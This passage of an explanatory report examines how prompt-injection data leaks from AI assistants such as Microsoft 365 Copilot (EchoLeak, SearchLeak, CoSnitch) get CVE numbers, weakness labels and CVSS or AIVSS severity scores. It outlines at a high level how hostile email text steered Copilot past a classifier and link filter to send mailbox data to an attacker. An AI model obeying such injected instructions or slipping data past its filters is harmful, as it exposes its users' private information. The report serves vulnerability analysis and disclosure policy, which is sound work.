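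- **The flaw is public.** The vendor has 72 hours. If it refuses or does not reply, its Root (the organisation that supervises it within the program) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If so, the Root must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

MITRE is Microsoft's Root, according to GCVE (2025), a database that reproduces CVE records. MITRE is also a CNA of last resort, and it assigned the CVE number for the Copilot flaw that allowed access to files outside the project folder.

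So only the route for flaws that are already public has a firm deadline. A researcher who wants Microsoft's bounty cannot use that route until the company has fixed the flaw. They can then publish and request a CVE number, but many will have little reason to, since they have already been paid and the flaw is gone.

A rule added in August 2026 requires a CNA to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict what is needed to assign and publish it. A CNA that doesn't do so loses its right of first refusal. The rule might give a researcher in Tenable's position, shut out of GitHub's only reporting channel, another place to request a CVE.

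When an appeal doesn't settle a dispute, the program can mark the record "disputed" and explain why, leaving readers to judge. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the board discussed in October 2025 whether to have a group make final decisions in such cases, but some participants preferred to keep showing both sides.

### Flaws on the vendor's own servers

The CVE system developed around software that customers install. If a database program had a flaw, administrators could use the CVE number to find the right update. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* required CNAs to check whether a flaw existed only in an online service before they assigned a number.

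Cloud providers generally did not disclose flaws they had fixed on their own servers unless customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024). In that announcement, Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install or change.

Lisa Olson, who wrote the announcement and has sat on the CVE board, pointed to the word "or" in a new rule. Under that rule, a CNA should disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm *or* if it requires someone outside the vendor to act or assess the risk. A serious flaw should therefore get a number under the first condition, even if the vendor has already fixed it for everyone.

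This is still only a recommendation, and the same rules forbid a CNA from assigning a number to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or plans to disclose. So if neither the vendor nor the finder discloses a leak, the vendor can fix it and leave it without a number, and break no requirement.

Microsoft's promise covers "critical" flaws, but it seems to assign CVE numbers to less severe ones too. The CVE Program's official record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives Copirate 365, Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a CVSS rating of only medium. Microsoft may still have considered the flaw critical, since it also marked SearchLeak critical despite a lower CVSS score. Either way, Copirate 365 got a CVE number although customers had no update to install.

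CNAs must tag a CVE record "exclusively-hosted-service" when every known affected product exists only as a fully hosted service. The records for EchoLeak and Copirate 365 both have this tag. If a flaw also affects software that customers run themselves, the CNA must leave the tag off.

Microsoft described CVE-2026-26133 as "AI command injection" in Microsoft 365 Copilot, almost exactly as it had described EchoLeak, but the two records differ in detail. EchoLeak's record has only a dash in the version field. For CVE-2026-26133, GCVE (2026) lists the Android app among the affected products and gives the version number below which it was vulnerable, so an administrator could check whether employees' phones had the repaired version.

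### Guidance on AI

The CVE Program has been trying for more than two years to agree on which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. It formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group surveyed its members on which cases they would number, and the CVE Program (2025) reported in January 2025 that the answers were "surprisingly mixed". Self-interest therefore cannot explain all of vendors' inconsistent decisions, because specialists with no product to protect might disagree too.

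By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and was meant to clarify when an AI flaw should get a CVE. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. That supports assigning CVE numbers to leaks product by product. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

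No final version seems to have appeared. The August 2026 rules do not mention prompt injection, and their only reference to AI is a rule that it cannot be the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a number. By then much of the program's attention had moved to flaws found *by* AI. According to notes by the CVE Program (2026), over 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, and participants complained of duplicate reports, false positives and a sharply rising workload. A CNA that receives a prompt-injection report must still rely on the general definition and its own judgment.

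### Five records compared

The five records below all concern Microsoft or Salesforce products. The last column shows what the victim must do, because a record can list "user interaction" as required without specifying a click.

| Leak or flaw | Product | CVE | Weakness label | Assigned by | Victim's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 | CWE-74 | Microsoft | Normal use only |
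| Copirate 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-24299 | CWE-77 | Microsoft | Some interaction |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-42824 | CWE-77 | Microsoft | One click |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Web | CVE-2026-24301 | CWE-77 | Microsoft | One click |
| Agentforce Vibes flaw | Salesforce Agentforce Vibes Extension | CVE-2025-64320 | CWE-1427 | Probably Salesforce | Unclear |

The SearchLeak details come from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) names the product and gives the label, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) shows that the attack required user interaction.

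CVE-2025-64320 identifies a flaw in Agentforce Vibes, Salesforce's AI coding tool. The vulnerability listing *CWE-1427* includes it among flaws in how products build prompts, which suggests prompt injection but does not establish that any data leaked. Salesforce probably assigned the number itself, since vendors normally get the first opportunity to do so.

Microsoft assigned all four Copilot numbers, so it has not used its control over its own products to keep these leaks out of the catalogue. But it has put very little in the records. EchoLeak, Copirate 365, SearchLeak and the flaw that affected the Android app all have the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The descriptions of Copirate 365 and SearchLeak are identical, and neither mentions prompt injection.

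A CVE record should contain enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, but these records barely do. Someone searching the catalogue for SearchLeak under "Copilot information disclosure" will find several entries, with only dates and scores to tell them apart. Another record with the same title, the CVE Program's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, attributes the disclosure to poor checking of the type of input, which could describe a prompt-injection leak or something quite different.

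Outsiders have had to match the researchers' names for these attacks to the CVE numbers. The day after Microsoft published its CoSnitch advisory, Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) gave both the name and the CVE number, and explained that a crafted link could expose information from services the victim had connected to Copilot. Microsoft's one-sentence description includes neither the name nor that explanation.

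GitLab, which makes software for managing code, published a more informative record in February 2025. In its description of CVE-2024-3303, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, GitLab explains in one sentence that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). It also lists the affected versions, but gives no details that would help someone carry out the attack.

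### What the weakness labels imply

A CVE record must specify the type or cause of the flaw, and CNAs should use a CWE label for this. The table lists three labels, from general to specific.

CWE-74 covers all kinds of injection. Its definition, quoted in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes software that builds "a command, data structure, or record" from outside input without neutralising special elements that change how another component interprets it. CWE-77 covers only command injection, as stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) explains. CWE-1427 is narrower still, covering only injection into prompts for large language models, and MITRE's *CWE-1427* listed it directly beneath CWE-77 as of January 2026.

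MITRE published CWE-1427 in November 2024, about seven months before EchoLeak became public, so Microsoft could have considered it for all four of its records. Microsoft first labelled EchoLeak CWE-77. On February 20, 2026, it replaced this with the less specific CWE-74, according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's copy of the record. A month later, Microsoft labelled Copirate 365 CWE-77. These choices follow no obvious principle, and the log includes no reason for the change.

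EchoLeak's cause differs from the familiar one that the two general labels suggest. In SQL injection, for example, a programmer can neutralise the stray quotation mark that would turn data into a command. EchoLeak's email steered the model with ordinary sentences, which contained no special character that could be removed to make them harmless.

CWE-74 does fit another part of EchoLeak quite well. Its full name refers to special elements "in Output Used by a Downstream Component". Copilot's answer was output, the browser was a downstream component, and the link notation that Microsoft's filter missed was a special element. The label could therefore refer to the filter gap or to the model following the email's instructions. Microsoft could repair only the filter gap with ordinary code. Its phrase "Ai command injection" suggests that it meant the model's behavior.

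CWE-1427 covers products that construct prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. This is much closer to what happens inside an assistant. But in an indirect attack the user is the victim, and the hostile text comes from a third party. MITRE warns people choosing labels that the root cause "might be a different weakness" when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. So Microsoft could give a respectable reason for not using CWE-1427 on these leaks, even though it was made for prompt injection, but that reason would hardly explain choosing a broader label.

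MITRE's suggested remedies also fit some products better than others. It rates cleaning up user-controlled input as highly effective, but acknowledges that there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious language from the rest. Cleaning works in MITRE's example, a program that expects two short identifiers and can reject anything else. An email assistant has to accept whatever people write in emails, so its developers can't apply such a rule.

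No single label describes a whole leak. A CVE record may list several causes, so Microsoft could have chosen one label for the untrusted text and another for the gap that let the data out, but EchoLeak and Copirate 365 have only one label each. A developer who read only those labels would learn that an injection occurred, but not that an image address, a link filter or a list of approved sites might need attention.

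The choice of label also affects what researchers can count. GCVE's *CWE-1427* listed 19 records with that label, the newest from August 2026. A count of prompt-injection flaws based on this list would miss all four Copilot leaks in the table. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in its supply chain and those involving attacks on AI. Maugeri could have done much of that sorting with a database query if the CVEs had been labelled consistently.

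### Leaks that seem to have no number

ForcedLeak, a leak from Salesforce's Agentforce platform for AI agents, does not seem to have a CVE number, and neither does CamoLeak, a leak through images in GitHub Copilot Chat. Both leaks are public and involved private data, and both vendors made changes in response. Under the CVE program's definition, both look like vulnerabilities, and each vendor should have assigned a number.

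One possible explanation is that both problems were in services that the vendors fixed themselves. Salesforce does assign CVE numbers to AI flaws in some of its products. The listing that contains CVE-2025-64320 has four flaws dated November 4, 2025, two in the Agentforce Vibes extension and two in Anypoint Code Builder. Both products are tools for developers. ForcedLeak, by contrast, affected a hosted platform. This fits a policy of numbering only flaws in software that customers install, but one missing number is not enough to establish such a policy.

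The missing CVE numbers have caused some confusion, because secondary pages about ForcedLeak and CamoLeak have supplied placeholders or the numbers of unrelated flaws. An unrelated number is worse than a placeholder, which leads to no record, so the error is obvious. A security team that looks up an unrelated number will find a genuine record for some other product and may conclude that the leak does not concern them. Software that matches CVE numbers against a list of installed products will also link the leak to the wrong product, and other writers may copy the number without checking it.

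Readers can catch such an error by comparing the article with the product, assigning organisation and description in the official record. In Microsoft's records, the product and assigner are easy to check, but the description may not show which Copilot leak the record covers. The researcher's own article is then the main evidence.

Zafran, a security company, argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. This argument is more persuasive for flaws that several organisations have to repair. GitHub, for example, did not need a CVE to turn off images in Copilot Chat. When a leak affects a single hosted service, the lack of an identifier mainly hurts customers and researchers, who have no reliable way to learn that the leak happened or to refer to it later.

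Because ForcedLeak and CamoLeak are public, someone could still request CVE numbers for them, which would start the 72-hour period. The program has been piloting a faster method, called "dibs", for assigning CVEs to flaws that are already public.

### A number with nothing to install

A reasonable argument against assigning CVEs to flaws in hosted services is that, if the vendor has already repaired a flaw for every customer, a CVE gives administrators another alert to read but nothing to do. Security teams already have more CVEs than they can investigate, and records that require no action distract them from those that do.

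Microsoft accepted part of this argument when it announced its 2024 policy, acknowledging that some customers would not want to spend time on such records. To let customers filter these CVEs out, it added a column to its Security Update Guide showing whether a flaw requires customer action, and provided similar information for automated tools. The CVE board considered "no-action CVEs" unsettled enough to propose them for a conference panel, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

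Filtering addresses the complaint about workload fairly well, but not the stronger complaint that the record is useless even to people who read it. The record can still help customers decide what to do when they have nothing to install. A company whose assistant was exposed to a leak for months might check its logs, replace passwords that employees had sent by email, or stop the assistant from reading mail from outside. The rules allow for this by treating a need for "risk assessment" as a reason to disclose, separate from a need for action.

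Microsoft's records contain little that such a company can use. The EchoLeak record contains no dates of exposure, no description of the data at risk, and no explanation of how an administrator might look for signs of an attack. Aim's article supplied most of what a customer would want to know. The sceptics are right on these points about the records Microsoft publishes, though a description as informative as GitLab's would answer much of their objection.

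Even a CVE record with few details shows that the vendor considers the flaw real. It can also make a candid vendor look careless. A buyer who counted CVEs would find several for leaks in Microsoft's hosted Copilot and none for ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, and might choose Salesforce, which had published less.

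## How is severity scored, and why do the scores disagree?

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue whose analysts often add their own scores to CVE records, gave it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS version 3.1. The scores differ because Microsoft and the NVD disagreed on two of the eight judgments that go into the formula. They agreed on two others that are just as open to dispute.

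### The base metrics and the formula

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* describes the base score as a measure of a flaw's lasting characteristics, assuming a reasonable worst case. To calculate the score, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. One of them, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies. Each value of the other seven has a number that goes into the formula.

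| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How near the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.5 if Scope is changed) |
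| User interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether damage extends beyond the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much private information the attacker obtains | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter information | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
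| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The formula turns these numbers into one figure for how easy the attack is and another for how much damage it does:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact if Scope is unchanged = 6.42 × combined loss
- Impact if Scope is changed = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵

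The analyst adds the exploitability and impact scores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if Scope is changed, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

The formula's constants come from the judgment of FIRST's working group, not from measurement. The group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. FIRST accepts an error of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values that the group considered high may score from 6.6 to 9.3. Both of EchoLeak's scores fall within that range.

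### EchoLeak's two scores

A vector is a short string that records the analyst's eight choices. In NVD's vector for EchoLeak, the first half, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, describes how easy the attack is, and the second half, S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, describes the damage. N means "network" under attack vector and "none" everywhere else. Under this vector, an attacker can reach Copilot over the internet easily, without an account or anyone's help, and the only damage is a serious loss of confidentiality.

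- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Score = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Intruder lists the same components, rounded to 3.9 and 3.6.

Microsoft's base vector, in Genevois Informatique's copy of the record, begins the same way but ends with S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N. It differs from NVD's in having a changed Scope and a low integrity loss. Changing Scope alone raises the impact to 3.993:

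- Score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6

Adding the low integrity loss raises the combined loss from 0.56 to 0.6568 and the impact to 4.717:

- Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

If the attack had needed a click, exploitability would have dropped to 2.835:

- Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) = 8.157, which rounds up to 8.2

The next table applies the same formula to the two metrics on which Microsoft and NVD agreed.

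| Change to the vector | NVD's version | Microsoft's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| User interaction required | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| High attack complexity | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Both | 5.3 | 6.9 |

Analysts who agree on every fact about the attack could therefore score EchoLeak anywhere from 5.3 to 9.3. Two different combinations of metric values in the table both give 7.5, so two analysts can also publish the same score while disagreeing about three metrics.

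Microsoft's full vector has three more entries, which indicate that no exploit code was available, an official fix existed and the flaw was confirmed. These temporal metrics adjust the score for circumstances that change over time. They multiply the base score of 9.3 by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, giving 8.1 after rounding up. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same temporal score for another Copilot flaw with an identical vector. News reports almost always quote the base score, so readers saw the flaw described as critical even though Microsoft's adjustments lowered it to high.

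### Is the mailbox under a separate authority?

Scope changes when a flaw in something governed by one security authority harms something governed by another. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that "defines and enforces access control", such as an operating system or a sandbox.

A language model isn't a security authority in this sense, because it doesn't enforce access rules. Scope therefore depends on whether Copilot, as a product, and the employee's mailbox come under different authorities. Copilot reads the mailbox with the employee's own permissions, which suggests that they share one. Two examples in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) support this interpretation. SQL injection usually leaves Scope unchanged if the website and its database share credentials. Scope is also unchanged when a malicious PDF exploits a simple PDF reader to compromise other files on the same computer,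 if the reader has no access controls of its own. An assistant that reads a malicious email and then exposes other emails looks quite similar.

Microsoft can cite the same guide to defend its score. A flaw in a website changes Scope if it affects visitors' browsers, and EchoLeak made the employee's browser send data to the attacker. FIRST also treats a database as part of an application if only that application uses it. Employees reach their mailboxes through Outlook as well as Copilot, so Microsoft could argue that the mailbox is a separate component. Once Scope has changed, the analyst scores the damage to whichever component suffered most. Microsoft could therefore cite the effect on the browser to justify the changed Scope, and the stolen mail to justify the high confidentiality loss.

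The browser example is probably Microsoft's best argument, but it makes the score depend partly on which exfiltration channel the attacker happened to find. If Copilot had sent the same data to the attacker directly from Microsoft's servers, the victim would have lost just as much, but there would be no browser to justify a changed Scope. Aim's term "LLM scope violation" doesn't help decide whether Scope changed, since it does not refer to security authorities.

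NVD's analysts also disagree with vendors about Scope in ordinary software. In one case, NVD changed a vendor's Scope to unchanged, commenting "No identification of security boundaries being crossed". NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025) includes the opposite correction, where the analyst identified a crossed boundary. It compares NVD's scores with the company's for 33 flaws in the company's monitoring software. NVD agreed with 140 of the company's 264 metric values, or 53%. This rate is in the lowest of NVD's three agreement bands, so it is an example of high disagreement rather than a typical result.

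Analysts who work from a public description can record only the boundaries mentioned in it, and Microsoft mentioned none in its one-sentence description of EchoLeak. NVD's lower score may therefore be partly due to how little Microsoft published.

Microsoft doesn't always treat Copilot leaks as changing Scope, either. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) covers an information disclosure flaw in Copilot's Business Chat with the same base vector that NVD gave EchoLeak, and therefore the same score of 7.5. The entry doesn't explain how the flaw worked, so the difference may have a good technical reason. Microsoft rated both this flaw and CVE-2025-59252 critical on its separate severity scale, although their CVSS scores differ by 1.8 points.

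### Is an ordinary question user interaction?

Microsoft and NVD both entered "none" for user interaction, in line with Aim's description of EchoLeak as zero-click. But a zero-click attack can still require user interaction under version 3.1, which counts any case where a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited". EchoLeak did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question. On a literal reading, that question counts as user interaction, so both scores are too high. NVD's would fall from 7.5 to 6.5, which is rated medium.

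There is a reasonable argument for "none". The metric is meant to separate attacks that the attacker can carry out at will from those that need a victim's cooperation. An employee who uses Copilot every day will ask it something without being persuaded to, and can't avoid the danger by being careful. Scoring this like a click on a suspicious link would understate the threat.

Still, the specification does not exempt routine actions. Its example of required interaction is a system administrator installing an application, which is not careless behaviour. The text therefore supports the literal reading better, although the two published scores contradict it. Microsoft has been inconsistent on this point, since it marked Copirate 365 as requiring interaction.

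### Does an unreliable attack have high complexity?

A language model may respond differently to the same email each time, and the search may not retrieve the email for every question. An attack that worked once may therefore fail later, even though neither the attacker nor the vendor has changed anything.

CVSS rates attack complexity as either low, if the attacker "can expect repeatable success", or high, if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. FIRST gives no success rate that separates the two. An injection that works nine times in ten is presumably repeatable. If it works only once in fifty times, a single attempt isn't reliable, but an attacker can easily send fifty emails.

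FIRST's examples of high complexity include attacks that need repeated attempts to win a race condition (a flaw that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order) and attacks that must overcome "advanced exploit mitigation techniques". Both are fairly close to prompt injection. EchoLeak depended on what the employee asked, and its email had to get past a classifier built to stop it. But FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses and default defences. Once Aim had found wording that the classifier let through, it did not have to find new wording for each victim.

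A low attack complexity rating seems right for EchoLeak if the finished attack worked reliably, however long it took to develop. When a leak's success rate is unknown, the rating is closer to a guess. The choice matters because rating EchoLeak's complexity as high would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5. Researchers can give assessors evidence for the rating by reporting how many attempts succeeded.

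### Is steering the answer an integrity loss?

EchoLeak did not alter or delete a single email. The only thing it changed was Copilot's answer.

FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". Microsoft's rating of low integrity loss is defensible because an outsider changed a Copilot answer that an employee relies on. NVD's rating of "none" is also defensible, because the user guide ties integrity to data used by the service, such as altered web content. The altered answer mattered mainly as a way to carry the stolen data out, so an analyst could reasonably treat it as part of the route rather than as separate damage.

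Whether EchoLeak is rated critical depends on this small judgment. With a changed Scope and no integrity loss, it would have scored 8.6. Under version 3.1, a data leak can't score above 8.6, even if it exposes everything, unless it is also scored as causing some loss of integrity or availability.

A larger integrity loss can offset the lower score a flaw gets for requiring user interaction. Intruder lists an open redirect in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a flaw that sends users to an untrusted site. It requires user interaction but still scores 9.3 because its vector has a high integrity loss. A security team that sorted its list by score would rank this flaw level with EchoLeak, which requires no user interaction.

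### Scores set by vendors and by finders

NVD could score EchoLeak because the leak had a CVE record. When a leak has no CVE, the only public score is often the finder's. Noma Security first rated ForcedLeak, its attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, at 9.1 and later at 9.4. Legit Security rated CamoLeak, its attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, at 9.6. Microsoft itself scored the one-click leak CoSnitch at 8.8.

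Finders have a commercial interest in high scores. Noma and Legit both sell security products, and a critical flaw in a famous company's assistant attracts more press coverage and customers than a medium one. Vendors have the opposite interest, because a low score worries fewer customers and makes a slow fix look less serious. These interests can affect scores even when both sides are honest, because scoring these leaks involves several choices between defensible values, and people tend to find the convenient value more convincing.

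The published scores fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because they concern different leaks in different products. Nobody seems to have published both a vendor's score and a finder's score for the same leak. EchoLeak also goes against the pattern, since Microsoft, the vendor, scored it higher than NVD, which had no product to sell. Microsoft's 8.8 for CoSnitch is not lenient either. A leak that requires a click and only exposes data can score at most 7.4 under version 3.1, so Microsoft must have included other damage.

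By the same reasoning, if the finders, Noma and Legit, used version 3.1, each of their scores includes an effect on integrity or availability as well as stolen data. That may be justified, since injected text can make an assistant do more than leak data. Readers need the vector to check this, not just a headline score such as "CVSS 9.4", and FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too.

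Analysts must also choose whether to score chained flaws together or separately. If several flaws combine into a working attack, FIRST lets an analyst give them one score, using the easiest conditions for the attacker from one flaw and the worst damage from another. A finder who demonstrates a complete leak will naturally score the chain. An engineer who receives only the faulty link filter might score that alone and find very little damage, since the filter holds no private data. FIRST asks analysts to list the individual flaws and their scores alongside the combined one.

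### The same leak under CVSS 4.0

CVSS version 4.0, which FIRST released on November 1, 2023, changes each of the four disputed metrics. The security company Rapid7 (2023) described the new exploitability metrics as a response to an "often cited lack of granularity".

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) gives user interaction three values instead of two. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has secretly modified. Active interaction requires a conscious step, such as accepting a security warning. Asking Copilot an ordinary question fits the passive value well, and this new value removes most of the earlier dispute. Clicking a crafted link, as in CoSnitch, is closer to active.

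Version 4.0 also splits attack complexity into two metrics. Attack complexity now covers only defences the attacker must get around, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. The new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally from how the system runs, including those that may require several attempts. An unreliable injection therefore belongs under attack requirements, though FIRST still does not say how unreliable it has to be.

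Under the new definition, EchoLeak's complexity could be rated high or low. It is high if the attack must evade "security-enhancing techniques in place", and EchoLeak evaded a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy. But it is low if the attacker doesn't have to tailor the evasion to each target, and one approach could work against every Copilot customer. High complexity lowers the severity score, so if an analyst chooses high, a vendor that adds a weak filter will lower the score of the next leak that gets through it.

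CVSS 4.0 has no Scope metric. Analysts instead record the damage to the vulnerable system separately from the damage to any other system, so each leak has two values for confidentiality, two for integrity and two for availability. This is clearer, but the analyst still has to decide whether Copilot and the mailbox are separate systems. FIRST defines a system by its "coherent function and set of security policies" and treats a product as a system if it serves a purpose from the customer's point of view. Copilot fits that description, but so does Microsoft 365, which includes both Copilot and the mailbox.

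INCIBE's entry listed EchoLeak's official version 4.0 score as "Pending analysis". Version 4.0 assigns each combination of values to a group with a score set by experts, then makes small adjustments within the group, so there is no short formula to work through by hand. The table below starts from low complexity, no attack requirements and a high confidentiality loss in the vulnerable system.

| User interaction | Damage to other systems | CVSS 4.0 base score |
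|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | 7.1 |
| None | None | 8.7 |
| None | High confidentiality loss | 9.2 |

The passive version matches what happened most closely, if Microsoft 365 counts as one system. Its score puts EchoLeak at high severity, not critical. The scores in the table still differ by 2.1 points, but an analyst can now say more precisely what the disagreement is about.

### Scoring systems designed for AI

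Some researchers think CVSS is the wrong tool for scoring attacks on language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and model theft. They had three language models score each attack under CVSS and three other systems, averaged the results and reviewed the models' reasoning. The scores varied little from attack to attack, so they concluded that many of the metrics are inadequate for this purpose.

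The finding is suggestive but not very strong. CVSS measures a flaw in a particular product, and the damage from a prompt injection depends on what that product can access. A general attack technique isn't tied to a product, so a scorer has to assume what it can access, such as a mailbox, and three models may well make similar assumptions. Averaging their scores also hides any disagreement between them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on existing CVEs, and the models largely reproduced the official values. But those CVEs date from 2014 to 2019, so the official values may have been in the models' training data.

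*SkillVetBench* (2026) studied skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Under CVSS 4.0, skills with prompt-injection problems averaged 3.57 and those that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the low band. A language model acting as judge still marked the data-exposing skills as suspicious. *SkillVetBench* attributes this disagreement to fixed scoring being unable to model a data-theft path that consists of instructions. EchoLeak is a counterexample, because its path consisted largely of instructions and Microsoft scored it 9.3. The low averages may result more from how the metrics were filled in than from CVSS itself.

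The most developed alternative is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. It is aimed at agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act through external tools. AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
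- AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics of the agent: autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

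For EchoLeak, AIVSS would start from the CVSS score of 7.1. Copilot mainly answered questions, so an assessor might give it a modest factor sum of 3. The uplift would then be 2.9 × 0.3 × 0.97, or 0.84, and the result 7.9. If the assessor rated Microsoft's safeguards as strong, the result would fall to 5.3, which is below the original CVSS score, even though OWASP calls that score a "baseline risk floor". OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can demonstrate otherwise, which is sensible given that all four of Microsoft's failed. But a vendor scoring its own product could rate its safeguards as strong, which would be a new and fairly powerful way to lower the score.

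In OWASP's example of an attacker gradually changing an assistant's goals through prompt injection, a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. The CVSS score is low partly because OWASP rated the attack as requiring active user interaction, since "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". But FIRST's CVSS rules count only interaction by people other than the attacker, so the CVSS score is probably too low and the increase too large.

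OWASP scores ten examples under both systems. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low, while under AIVSS, seven are critical and three high. High scores are expected because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate the most serious risks to agents, but a scale that rates everything near the top does little to help a security team decide what to fix first.

AIVSS and CVSS also treat unreliability in opposite ways. An attack that works only sometimes can get a lower CVSS score because the attacker can't rely on it. AIVSS raises the score when an agent responds unpredictably, since this makes the agent harder for its owner to trust. Each approach makes sense separately, but an analyst who applies both will subtract for unpredictability in the base score and add for it in the uplift.

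The best part of AIVSS is its advice on large uplifts, where most of the score comes from the agent's capabilities. OWASP recommends restricting those capabilities, for example by reducing the agent's autonomy or its access to tools, and warns that patching the technical flaw alone will not reduce the risk much. A CVSS base score measures how severe a leak was, but CVSS has no equivalent advice on whether the vendor should repair a filter or reconsider what the assistant can access.

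AIVSS is still at an early stage. OWASP announced the current version, 0.8, on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still gave the version as 0.8 in mid-2026. OWASP published it jointly with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with a document mapping one to the other. AIVSS therefore has some institutional support, but this doesn't show that vendors score their flaws with it, and Microsoft's Copilot records use CVSS.

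No study seems to have tested whether two assessors would give the same flaw the same AIVSS score. AIVSS requires ten more judgments than CVSS, so assessors have more chances to disagree. OWASP acknowledges that the 0.67 for strong safeguards is a provisional value the designers agreed on, and it asks users for data to calibrate it. It also advises against treating small differences within a severity band as meaningful, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 should have the same priority.

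### The case for keeping CVSS

AIVSS cannot settle the disputes about EchoLeak, because it starts from a CVSS score. An assessor must still decide whether asking Copilot a question counts as user interaction and where Copilot's system boundary lies. Assessors would face similar questions even if an AI-specific system replaced CVSS completely, because the uncertainty comes from the products.

CVSS also makes it easy to see where scorers disagree. Microsoft's vector and NVD's, for example, differ on Scope and integrity. If each had published only a rating such as "critical" or "high", readers would know that the two disagreed but not why.

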